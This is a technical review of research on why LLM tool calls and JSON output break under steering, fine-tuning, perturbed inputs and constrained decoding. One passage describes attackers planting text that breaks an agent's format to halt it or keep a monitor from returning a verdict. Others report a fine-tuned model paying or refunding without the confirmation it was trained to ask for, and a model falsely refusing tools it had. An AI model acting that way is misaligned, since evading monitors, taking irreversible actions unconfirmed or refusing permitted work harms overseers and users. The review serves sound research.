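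Chen and colleagues then asked Llama-3.1-8B to write its actions as JSON. The vector made from headings still removed 63.9% of the tool calls, but accuracy only fell from 33.0% to 32.5%. A vector made from JSON examples also reduced tool use, but accuracy collapsed because the model produced malformed output. They describe these tests, which covered one model and one subject, as preliminary.

The contrast is still useful because both cases had the same goal and output format. Perhaps the JSON-derived vector also contained differences between positions in the JSON, so adding it disturbed the punctuation. If that guess is right, a refusal vector computed from ordinary conversations might leave tool calls mostly intact, while one computed from an agent's own tool calls might not. Steering can also interfere in the other direction, since researchers have found that steering a model towards valid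 JSON can weaken its refusals.

A model that refuses in prose produces no tool call, so researchers measuring how refusal steering affects format would have to count refusals separately from broken calls. They would also have to include harmless requests, where a missing call is more likely to be a fault.

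## What does fine-tuning do to format?

Many models learn to write tool calls through fine-tuning, but further fine-tuning can make them stop. A developer who trains a model on mathematics or trading code may get a better specialist that can no longer write a call the parser accepts. This can happen simply because the new training data contains no tool calls, even if it contains no broken JSON.

### How training overwrites a habit

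Supervised fine-tuning shows a model example answers and adjusts its weights to make each token of those answers more likely. For each token, it tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

```
loss = −log(p)
```

If the model gives the example's token a probability of p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the scores of other tokens, especially those with high probability. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

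Suppose a model with a search tool starts its answers to hard theorems with the tool-call tag 98% of the time, and is then fine-tuned on answers that all start with a proof. Training on each example strongly lowers the tag's probability. If the training prompts list no tools, the model could in principle learn to skip calls only when no tools are listed. But the same weights handle prompts with and without tools, so the model can also become less likely to call tools when it has them.

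In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these tokens "confident conflicts" because the model was nearly sure of a different token. When they left the most extreme conflicts out of training, the model lost almost no general ability. But training with a similar filter lowered a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's mathematics score from 68.3 to 65.6, so the model needs to learn from some of these tokens.

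The same fine-tuning run can make a model's answers more accurate and its formatting worse. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on mathematics raised correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following format constraints, and its score on hard instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

Fine-tuning can leave a model almost unable to make correct tool calls. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, mainly proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training cut the model's accuracy on part of the Berkeley function-calling benchmark from 89.4% to 4.6%. The scores don't distinguish missing calls from malformed ones.

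### Unclosed tags in a trading model

Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich (2026), in *QuantCode Model*, describe a format failure they found only when preparing a model for use. They wanted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to write trading programs inside a plugin for developers. They first trained it on five to six billion tokens of trading code, as raw text without conversations, and the share of its programs that passed every check on the first try rose from 27.8% to 33.0%. The share rose to 58.2% after they trained the model on about 800 requests paired with working programs.

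In the plugin, however, its tool calls often had unclosed tags. The parser couldn't recover a call from these, so no tool ran, and the agent stalled or fell back to plain text. The problem appeared after the first stage of training, and the second stage, which included no tool calls, didn't fix it. Their trading benchmark didn't detect the problem because it takes a block of code from the reply and never requires a tool call.

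The first stage also made the model worse at using feedback. With up to ten attempts and an error report after each failure, the original model improved from 22.3% to 47.5%, but after the first stage it improved only from 32.3% to 32.5%. Chernysh and colleagues suspect that training on raw code caused both problems. After the second stage, the model again improved over ten attempts, from 58.3% to 79.5%, but its tags were still broken, so the two problems are at least partly separate.

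They then tried to bring the format back by averaging the weights of the specialised and original models:

```
merged = 0.65 × specialised + 0.35 × original
```

The merged model still wrote malformed tags. It was then trained on records of a larger Qwen model working as an agent, with every tool call included in the text to imitate. After this training, the parser accepted its calls again, but the recovered model was a worse agent than the original. On about 200 tasks from real trading repositories, the original solved 23.7%, while two recovered versions, trained with different limits on record length, solved 16.3% and 13.0%.

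The team checked only informally that the format had recovered, and kept no parse rate. They also couldn't score the specialised model on the repository tasks before recovery, because broken calls stalled the model. The remaining loss could therefore come from the trading data, the merge or the recovery training.

A mistake in the training method can produce the same symptom. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to teach small models to avoid bad tool calls by making the text of those calls less likely. In their first attempt, that text included the closing tag, which good calls also need. This error and two others in the loss produced models that left 29–68% of their tool-call blocks unclosed, and the problem was not visible in the training curves.

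### Learning the choice and the format separately

Training can also improve a model's choice of tool while making its calls harder to parse. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026), a small student project, trained Llama-3.1-8B on four groups of tools, one after another, to predict the next call in a conversation. One version's prompts left out the earlier calls and their results, while the other's included the full history. The table shows both versions' results on 440 test examples after training on the last group.

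| Result | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 172 | 251 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 74 | 54 |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | 47 | 22 |
| Wrong tool | 102 | 12 |
| Malformed or missing call | 45 | 101 |

Averaged over the four groups, exact calls rose from 39.2% to 56.9%. Calls to the wrong tool nearly disappeared, but malformed or missing calls more than doubled. Some of those unreadable replies may have contained wrong tools, so the count of 12 wrong tools is probably too low. Even so, the model with the history named the right tool in 327 readable calls, compared with 293 for the model without it.

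The history shows which steps are done, which helps the model choose the next one but doesn't directly teach it to close a bracket. B and colleagues suggest that longer prompts may make exact formatting harder. The cause is uncertain because they used one random seed and a strict parser, and the version with the history was trained on 25% more tokens. The counts still show that one accuracy figure can rise while format gets worse.

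Kovalenko and Redchych separated the two kinds of learning by changing the parser. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored zero on one part of the Berkeley benchmark because it wrote its calls as Python code or in other forms that the official parser couldn't read. With a tolerant parser, it scored 24.7%. After fine-tuning, it scored 74.5% with the official parser, so about a third of the improvement came from format alone. The rest came from calling tools more often and structuring multiple calls correctly.

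### Valid JSON with the wrong value

Fine-tuning can also damage a single field while leaving the format intact. slotloss' *Fixing Fine-Tuned JSON*, the website of a free tool for checking fine-tuned models, gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter model that turned flight bookings into JSON. Every output was valid JSON, but the model filled the `refundable` field with that field's most common value in its training data, regardless of the booking. A parser can't detect this error, and constrained decoding can't prevent it, because true and false are both valid values for the field.

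The average loss can fall despite such a failure, so a developer who watches only the average can miss it. For example, a record might have 40 tokens, one of which is the true-or-false value. If training lowers the loss by 0.05 on each of the other 39 tokens and raises it by 1 on that value, the total still falls by 0.95.

The example needs some caution, partly because its author sells a fine-tuning service. According to the website, every output had the wrong refund policy, but a model that always writes the most common value is right whenever that value is correct. The related conference paper, *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026), supports the broader point. In its tests of Qwen2.5 models at three sizes, the loss on some parts of the output rose while the average loss fell.

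In an independent study, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to copy how GPT-5-nano extracts data from web pages. The share of outputs that matched their schema rose from 79.5% to 91.7%. The extracted values also improved, but their similarity to GPT-5-nano's values reached only 0.46 out of 1.

The examples the small model copied were flawed. The researchers kept only the GPT-5-nano outputs that matched their schemas, but when they checked 100 of these by hand, they changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%). Filtering training data with a validator therefore removes format failures but leaves content failures like these. The study doesn't test whether the small model fell back on common values.

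### Using a validator as the reward

Reinforcement learning can train format more directly. The model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, used a schema validator for much of the score, together with a learned reward model. They compared each answer with the others:

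```
advantage = own reward − average reward of the other answers
```

If four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best has an advantage of about 0.67 and the worst about −0.67. With a pass-or-fail reward, answers to a hard schema may all score zero, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. The researchers' validator therefore gave partial credit for the share of correct tokens, even when the JSON didn't parse.

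Two Llama models were tested on schemas kept out of training and on JSON tool calls from the user-contributed part of the Berkeley benchmark.

| Test | Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New schemas | 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| New schemas | 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Tool calls | 8B | 24.1% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Tool calls | 3B | 35.7% | 64.1% | 57.0% |

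Reinforcement learning was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning on new schemas. On tool calls, it improved both models but beat supervised fine-tuning only for the larger one. Most of that lead came from requests that none of the tools fitted, where the model should not call a tool. Reinforcement learning scored 65.7% on these, compared with 25.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On requests with a single available function, both methods scored 72.1%.

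The 8B model also kept more of its other abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. On a set of hard mathematics problems with answers in JSON, its score fell from 85.6% to 63.8% after supervised fine-tuning but reached 88.0% after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea of confident conflicts, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, which rarely contain tokens it assigns a very low probability. The smaller model's score on a general knowledge test, however, fell from 62.4% to 58.0%.

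Training the model to write comments about the structure as it went helped more than partial credit did. In shorter runs with the 3B model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the schema score from 28.5% to 31.2%, partial credit raised it to 35.6%, and training with comments raised it to 44.9%. Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so software would have to remove them before parsing.

A validator also can't reward a correct value unless the schema specifies it. In the main training task, the model could mostly make up any content that fit the schema, so a developer who needs accurate extraction would have to score the values separately.

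### Adding tool calls to the training data

Training on a small set of examples can be enough to restore tool calls. Chung and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover on 100 records in which a model searched a library of theorems before writing a proof. Its accuracy on the Berkeley prompts rose from 4.6% to 83.8%, close to the original 89.4%, and training on 18,000 records did no better. The training went through the 100 records 128 times, so there was more of it than the number of records suggests.

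Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The fast recovery on tools unrelated to theorems is good evidence for this. They also argue that the format transferred from XML-style calls in training to JSON in the benchmark. This is less convincing, because their sample training call is a JSON object between Qwen3's usual tags.

The recovered model called tools too readily, probably because every training record contained a call. When no tool fitted the request, it correctly refrained from calling one only 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for the original Qwen model. Merging with the original model was no better, because the model failed more proofs as it regained tool use.

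Public tool-use data can cause the opposite problem. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 21,000 examples, of which roughly 780 contained stock refusals, such as claiming to have no access to a tool. The model solved 99.4% of tasks like those in its training data, but its accuracy on the Berkeley prompts fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. On those prompts, it often said it lacked a tool it had just been given.

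Removing the refusals and limiting other examples without tool calls restored accuracy to 84.8%, but the model then held back only 75.0% of the time when no tool fitted, compared with 88.8% originally. Adding 1,500 examples in which the available tools were related to the request but couldn't fulfil it raised that rate to 89.6%. A useful mix therefore needs examples of when to call a tool and when not to, as well as examples of the format.

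### Methods that limit forgetting

Another approach is to change the training itself. Diao and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a measure of how undecided the model is:

```
new loss = uncertainty × −log(p)
```

The uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, so a token that contradicts a confident prediction has little effect, while one the model was unsure about has almost its full effect. In a test on Qwen3-4B with tool-call data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's Berkeley score from 60.5 to 61.4 and lowered its average on three general tests by 6.3 points. With the new loss, the Berkeley score reached 60.8 and the general average fell by 3.6 points.

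In this experiment, the method protected general abilities while the model learned tool calls. A trading or mathematics specialist needs its tool calls protected while it learns its subject, but Diao and colleagues didn't measure tool calls after training on other subjects. The method would also slow down a developer who wants to replace one envelope with another, because it protects firm habits like the old envelope.

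A more common method penalizes the model when its predictions drift from the original model's. In the same study, this penalty reduced the drop in general performance after mathematics training from 4.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it increased the drop from 3.2 to 3.9 points, and the mathematics score reached only 53.6, compared with 66.5 without the penalty.

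*RAFT* (2026) also changes the training data. Before fine-tuning, the original model rewrites each training answer in its own style, so that the answers contain fewer tokens it would be unlikely to produce. For tool calls, a developer would also have to check that the rewriting keeps the syntax around each call intact.

### Do the gains carry over to unseen schemas?

Format gains from fine-tuning can carry over to new schemas and tools, but often only in part. The strongest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested on 3,746 schemas kept separate from the training set. But both sets came from the same public collections, so a company's private schemas may differ more from the training data. The study by Brach and colleagues can't be used to judge whether gains carry over, because its main test set overlaps with its training data.

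Kovalenko and Redchych trained models on an office assistant's tools and then tested them on 17 shopping tools they had never seen. The 4B Qwen3 model completed 82.6% of the shopping tasks, up from 74.4% before training, and the 1.7B version completed 53.6%, up from 12.6%. The two models differed less on the office tasks, where both completed about 99%. These scores cover whole tasks, so they measure more than format.

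The office training also taught the models to ask for confirmation before any action they couldn't undo, but the habit transferred badly to shopping. Over 547 tasks, the original 4B model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, and the trained one 24 times.

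## Can inputs alone break the format?

Inputs alone can break an unmodified model's format, but most published tests suggest that this is uncommon. When researchers reword a request, translate it or add tools to the list, models mostly still write valid calls but put the wrong tool or value in them. Text full of quotation marks or brackets is a more direct risk to the format, because the model may have to copy it into JSON. Very few studies have measured the effect of inputs written specifically to make the reply unreadable.

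With the weights fixed, changing the prompt alters the scores of every token that follows. Like rounding errors, a small change should mostly affect tokens that barely outscored the alternatives. The model usually copies a tool call's values from the request, so the user's spelling and language can end up in the call. The envelope and field names come from training and the tool descriptions, so rewording a request affects them less directly.

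### Paraphrases and longer tool lists

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested nine models on 200 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark. They reworded the requests in one test and added related tools in another, where the average number of tools available rose from 2.7 to 5.6. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives syntax errors as a share of the failures caused by the extra tools.

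| Model | Original | Reworded request | More tools | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% | 26% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 33% |

Rewording requests seems to lower scores more than adding extra tools does, but much of the drop came from how answers were scored. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", which the reworded version changed to "Miami,FL". The models copied the new spelling, which wasn't on the benchmark's list of accepted answers. Mismatched values accounted for 70–90% of the errors after rewording, and a real weather service might have accepted many of them.

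The extra tools caused more genuine mistakes. One model, asked for Manchester United's ranking, requested the whole league table when another tool could have looked up the team. The three models not shown made no syntax errors. The 33% for o1-mini probably represents only a few broken calls, because its net loss with the longer list was four tasks out of 200. Real agents may have far more than six tools.

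*When Simulation Lies* reports a smaller effect from a larger test. Across 21 models with up to 32 billion parameters, changes to what the model observes lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The instructions for rewording requests in the related *AgentRobustBench* (2026) forbid any change to names, places, numbers or dates. That rule would have prevented the Miami problem, so it may explain part of the difference.

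Johnson and colleagues reworded the system prompts and tool descriptions instead of the requests. The accuracy of structured tool calls barely changed, from 68.4% to 69.9%, while the accuracy of tool requests written in plain language fell from 89.6% to 85.3%. If the rigid format were especially sensitive to wording, the accuracy of structured calls should have fallen more.

Newer models also rarely break the format. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Changing the tools' names and descriptions lowered average success from 97.9% to 91.8%, and changing the requests lowered it to 77.3%. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for about 89% of the failures in the first test and 90% in the second, and schema violations were comparatively rare.

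Some of the changed requests were vague, distracting or contradictory, so the 77.3% doesn't measure the effect of harmless rewording alone. The scoring program also attributed each failure to its earliest likely cause, so it may have counted some malformed calls as wrong tools. But one test supports the diagnosis for the changed tool names. When Zheng and colleagues put a clear alias beside each obscure name, GPT-5.4 mini's success rose from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30.

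There is less evidence about long conversations. B and colleagues saw more malformed calls with full histories, but differences in training may have caused part of the increase.

### Requests in other languages

Many tools accept only English values, whatever language the user writes in. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated Berkeley requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools in English. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and several from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and counted syntax errors separately from wrong values.

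The main new failure was a correct value in the wrong language. Whether this is also a format failure depends on the schema. Take the weather tool from the start of this report, which accepts any string as a city but only two values for the unit:

```
{"city": "París", "unit": "celsius"}        fits the schema
{"city": "Paris", "unit": "centígrados"}    does not fit
```

Both lines are valid JSON. The first might still fail if the weather service doesn't recognise the Spanish spelling.

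When Luo and colleagues translated the request but kept the required values in English, these errors mostly disappeared. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes did as well as they did with fully English requests, or better, so the models had understood much of the foreign text. Some errors were true format failures, and the smaller Llama 3.1 made more syntax errors than the larger one.

Igbo, the least common language, caused fewer errors than Chinese or Hindi. For DeepSeek V3.2, *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) reports error rates of 10% in English, 18% in Igbo, 40% in Hindi and 49.5% in Chinese. Luo and colleagues found that models seldom copied Igbo words into their calls, which would explain the lower rate. Their errors in Igbo more often came from misunderstanding the request.

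Telling the model to use English values helped, but not consistently. Translating the request before the model saw it generally worked better than translating the values afterwards. Neither method restored English-level accuracy, partly because translation changed wording that the benchmark required exactly. For Igbo, translation helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

Other tools need values in the user's language, such as a grocery order in Spanish. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on this opposite requirement:

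| Requirement met | Share of test requests |
|---|---|
| Attempted a call | 99.6% |
| Also chose the right tool and argument names | 91.5% |
| Also used the right language for the values | 52.3% |
| Whole call matched the expected one | 32.3% |

The steep drop comes after the model gets the structure right. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose requests that needed translated values or had already caused a language error. Fine-tuning raised the share of calls with values in the right language to 79.1% and the share of fully matching calls to 67.4%.

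Two other studies found a loss of accuracy but can't show how much of it comes from format errors. Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, found that Arabic requests lowered the accuracy of five open models by an average of 5–10%, whether the tool descriptions were in Arabic or English. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average task success fell from 68% to 55% when the tool descriptions mixed five languages, and most of that drop occurred when the second language was added.

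### Quotation marks, brackets and tags

Stray punctuation around a question can change a model's answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra characters and other changes that shouldn't affect the answer to multiple-choice questions, then asked models for the letter of the answer. The table shows the average loss in percentage points across six tests for the most harmful change of each type.

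| Model | Typos and other word changes | Characters added at both ends | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The added characters were spaces, line breaks or quotation marks. They hardly changed the two commercial models' scores but greatly lowered those of the two small ones. The scores count a wrong letter and an unreadable reply alike, so they can't show which became more common. They also can't show whether the models would have broken JSON, because a single-letter answer has no brackets to close or quotation marks to escape.

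Escaping becomes necessary when a model copies text into a JSON string. Suppose a user asks an agent to save the note *Anna said "call me" today*:

```
correct:  {"note": "Anna said \"call me\" today"}
broken:   {"note": "Anna said "call me" today"}
```

JSON requires a backslash before a quotation mark inside a string. Without the backslash, the decoder treats the quotation mark before "call" as the end of the note and reports an error at that word.

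Backslashes and line breaks need escaping too, so program code, file paths and poems all carry some risk of breaking the format. Long texts give the model more chances to make a mistake, but none of the function-calling studies above reports how often this happens.

Curly brackets inside a JSON string need no escaping, and a proper decoder treats them as ordinary text. A simpler program that finds the end of an object by counting brackets can stop in the wrong place. Tags can cause a similar problem. If a user asks an agent to save a manual about tool calling, the manual may contain the closing tag the parser looks for. A parser that doesn't check whether the tag is inside a quoted string could then cut the call short, even though the model copied the text correctly.

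Brackets in the input can also cause the model itself to make mistakes. Gao and colleagues showed this with a small Python model, but it isn't clear how often it happens in larger models.

Developers can avoid much of this risk by having the model give a document's ID instead of copying a long text. Ordinary software can then fetch the text and escape it with a standard library.

### Malformed data

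Changing text that a model only reads seems to damage the content of its output more than the format. Zheng and colleagues altered tool results, such as by renaming fields, removing information or adding competing answers. Average success fell to 45.5%, the lowest of their four main tests, and wrong values accounted for 91.7% of the failures. Renaming and rearranging the fields alone reduced success to 46.0%.

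Some of these tasks were very hard or impossible, so the low scores don't come only from models misreading usable data. When information was missing, models succeeded 14.2% of the time, and a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in only 68.3% of a sample of those cases.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes malformed data in a set of 828 requests for testing guards on research agents. For this category, o4-mini turned harmless requests into broken JSON, YAML (another data format) and tables, with faults such as missing keys and unbalanced brackets. The guard has to classify each input and rate its severity.

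The study tests whether a guard can detect bad formatting in someone else's text, not whether bad formatting in the input damages the guard's own reply. Its measures include missed threats, false alarms and unnecessary refusals, but not how often the guard's replies can be parsed. The system uses the guard's confidence score to flag uncertain decisions for a person to check, so a separate check would have to catch any reply with no readable score.

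### Deliberate disruption

The evidence on deliberate format disruption is limited. The function-calling studies above mostly use changes that could occur by accident, and their failure rates are averages over many inputs. A parsing failure on one ordinary request in a thousand may be acceptable if the failures are accidental, but an attacker needs only one input that reliably breaks the format.

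Disrupting an agent may also be easier than controlling it. An attacker who wants a particular harmful action needs the agent to produce a valid call, but any reply that the parser rejects may be enough to stop the agent. Anyone who writes a web page, email or document that the agent reads might therefore be able to halt its task. If a monitor reads the same text, the writer might also be able to prevent the monitor from returning a verdict. Whether the action then goes ahead depends on whether the system fails open or closed.

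An untrusted caller can supply a schema as well as the text of a request, and the schema itself can affect whether a model refuses.

Modified models might be easier to disrupt, by accident or on purpose. If quantisation or pruning has already reduced a token's margin, a smaller change to the prompt should be enough to change the model's choice of token. The studies above don't test this prediction. Kubrak and colleagues used a quantised copy of Llama 3.3 70B but didn't run the original for comparison. A proper test would give both versions the same ordinary and altered inputs, and check whether altering the inputs increases parse failures more in the modified model.

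## Does constrained decoding solve the problem?

Constrained decoding can prevent most of the parse failures described so far by ruling out invalid tokens, but the remaining tokens can still form a wrong answer. It acts during generation and does not change the weights, so a developer can add it to a quantised, pruned, steered or fine-tuned model without retraining. OpenAI and Google offer it through their services, and open-source engines such as XGrammar, Outlines, Guidance and llama.cpp provide it for models that developers run themselves.

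### How the mask works

The engine first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are acceptable. The rest is a loop, which Geng and colleagues set out roughly like this:

```
1. Update the grammar's state with the text so far.
2. Find every token that may come next. Mask the others.
3. Run the model to get a probability for each token.
4. Set the masked probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.
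5. Choose a token. If it is the end token, stop.
6. Otherwise add it to the text and return to step 1.
```

Rescaling, or renormalising, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again:

```
new p(token) = p(token) / Z
```

Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Dividing by it keeps the ratios between those tokens the same.

The second step is the hard one, because tokens don't line up with the symbols of JSON. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that one token may contain only part of the word `true`, while another contains two closing brackets of different kinds. The engine has to check which of tens of thousands of tokens are allowed each time the model generates one, so it does much of the work in advance.

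This example uses the weather tool again, with a user who wants the temperature in Paris in degrees centigrade. It assumes that the grammar requires both fields in a fixed order without spaces, and that each word is one token. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Text so far | Likeliest tokens | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{` 0.38 | `{` | `{` 1.00 |
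| `{` | `"city"` 0.95, `city` 0.04 | `"city"` | `"city"` 1.00 |
| `{"city":"` | `Paris` 0.97, `London` 0.01 | almost any text | almost unchanged |
| `{"city":"Paris","unit":"` | `centigrade` 0.70, `fahrenheit` 0.16, `celsius` 0.10, `kelvin` 0.04 | `fahrenheit`, `celsius` | `fahrenheit` 0.62, `celsius` 0.38 |

In the first row, the mask prevents a reply that opens with prose. In the last row, it does harm. The likeliest word is a synonym of the right answer, but it isn't on the schema's list. The grammar contains no information about meaning, so the mask can't pass the 0.70 for `centigrade` on to `celsius`. After rescaling, most of the probability goes to the wrong unit, and the likeliest result is:

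```
{"city":"Paris","unit":"fahrenheit"}
```

This call fits the schema, so the function will run. Without the mask, a validator would have rejected `centigrade`, and the software could have retried the request. Geng and colleagues give a similar invented example, in which the mask blocks the comma in 89,000 and the model ends up writing 890000.

### What the guarantee covers

Bhat and colleagues define a correct mask as one that allows a token exactly when some further sequence of tokens would complete a valid text, and allows the end token exactly when the text is already valid. If the model ends its own reply under such a mask, the reply must fit the grammar.

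They proved this for one algorithm, GreatGramma, and checked the proof by computer. In the process, they found a bug in the published version that could allow the end token in the middle of an unfinished symbol. They also cite earlier research showing that some other fast algorithms let invalid text through, blocked valid text or never finished their preparation on simple grammars.

Even a perfect mask guarantees only that a valid ending exists, not that the model will reach it. If the reply hits its token limit first, the program receives broken JSON. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes masked models that kept opening new objects and arrays, each legal, without closing them all. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens hardly increased the share of outputs that matched their schema. Diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing left to right, have the same problem. *Constrained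 Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) reports syntax errors when too few blanks remain to complete the structure.

The guarantee covers content only where the schema restricts it, for example by limiting the unit to two words.

### How many real schemas work

The grammar must also match the schema, but engines often support only part of JSON Schema. JSONSchemaBench (Geng et al.) tests this support with about 10,000 schemas from real software. The table shows the share of schemas in each collection for which the model produced a valid output. The first collection consists of function calls, and the others contain GitHub schemas with 10–30, 30–100 and 100–500 fields.

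| Engine | Function calls | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

All rows except the last are for the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, so OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable. Masking helped little with the function calls, which the small model already handled well, and much more with larger schemas. Outlines did worse than no masking on three of the collections, mainly because it often exceeded the time limit.

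The low scores have different causes. OpenAI's service refused most of the GitHub schemas, but almost all of its outputs were valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas, and only 41% of those led to a valid output. In a separate test of 45 JSON Schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid text for 38 features, while Guidance did so for one. Refusing a schema is safer than enforcing it too loosely, because the developer can see a refusal, whereas a loose grammar leaves the model to follow the missing rules.

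These results date from January 2025. Newer figures suggest that coverage has improved but is still incomplete. *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning source texts into JSON, found that XGrammar compiled 798 of its 851 test schemas. The other 53 used unsupported rules, such as a ban on duplicate items. *DConstrain* (2026), an engine for diffusion models, compiled 81.4% of 5,754 schemas from JSONSchemaBench.

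*DConstrain* also tests XGrammar on 305 difficult schemas that the paper's own engine had rejected. A recent version of XGrammar returned grammars for 298 of them, but some of those grammars accepted JSON that broke the original schema. An older version accepted the same invalid texts for 123 schemas. Developers who use masking therefore still need to check the output with an ordinary validator.

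Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on running models, found that masking slowed a recent version of vLLM by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Guidance can speed up generation because it fills in text that the schema fixes, such as field names, without running the model for each token.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

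Researchers disagree about whether structured output harms a model's reasoning, and whether the harm comes from requesting a format or enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the effects of requesting and enforcing separately. Six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered mathematics, science and logic questions freely, then with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same kind of request plus a mask to enforce the format.

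| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by about four points, and the decoding mask lowered them by less than two. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed the effect when the format was only requested.

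*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern on school mathematics. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. But when Geng and colleagues tested the same Llama model on the same benchmark, using a schema with a field for reasoning before the answer, masking raised its score by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Masking therefore does not always lower this model's accuracy, and its effect must depend heavily on details such as the prompt, the schema and the engine.

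Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. By the rescaling formula, the probability of the correct answer under the mask is:

```
p(correct, masked) = p(correct) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step along the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so masking can only raise the correct answer's probability or leave it unchanged. The proof holds if the schema permits the correct answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. A mask over the whole reply can also change the reasoning, which may explain some of the losses.

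The temperature example satisfies both conditions, and masking raises the probability of `celsius` from 0.10 to 0.38. It also raises the probability of `fahrenheit` from 0.16 to 0.62. The proof treats `centigrade` and `fahrenheit` as equally bad, even though `centigrade` is a visible error and `fahrenheit` would go undetected.

Differences in scoring also explain part of the wider disagreement. When a reply didn't parse, Lee and colleagues searched it for the answer and gave credit if they found it, so masking couldn't raise the score by making a correct answer readable. Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, which is closer to what happens in software with a strict parser. In their experiments on ten models, with the prompt and format held constant, masking matched or beat free generation. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from giving the engine information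 about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters.

Constrained decoding also tends to help when the task is to fill in a record. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 100 requests, each with a schema and one correct JSON output. Masking with a grammar for the specific schema produced more exact matches than masking with a general JSON grammar, which produced more than no masking.

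### Stronger models and harder tasks

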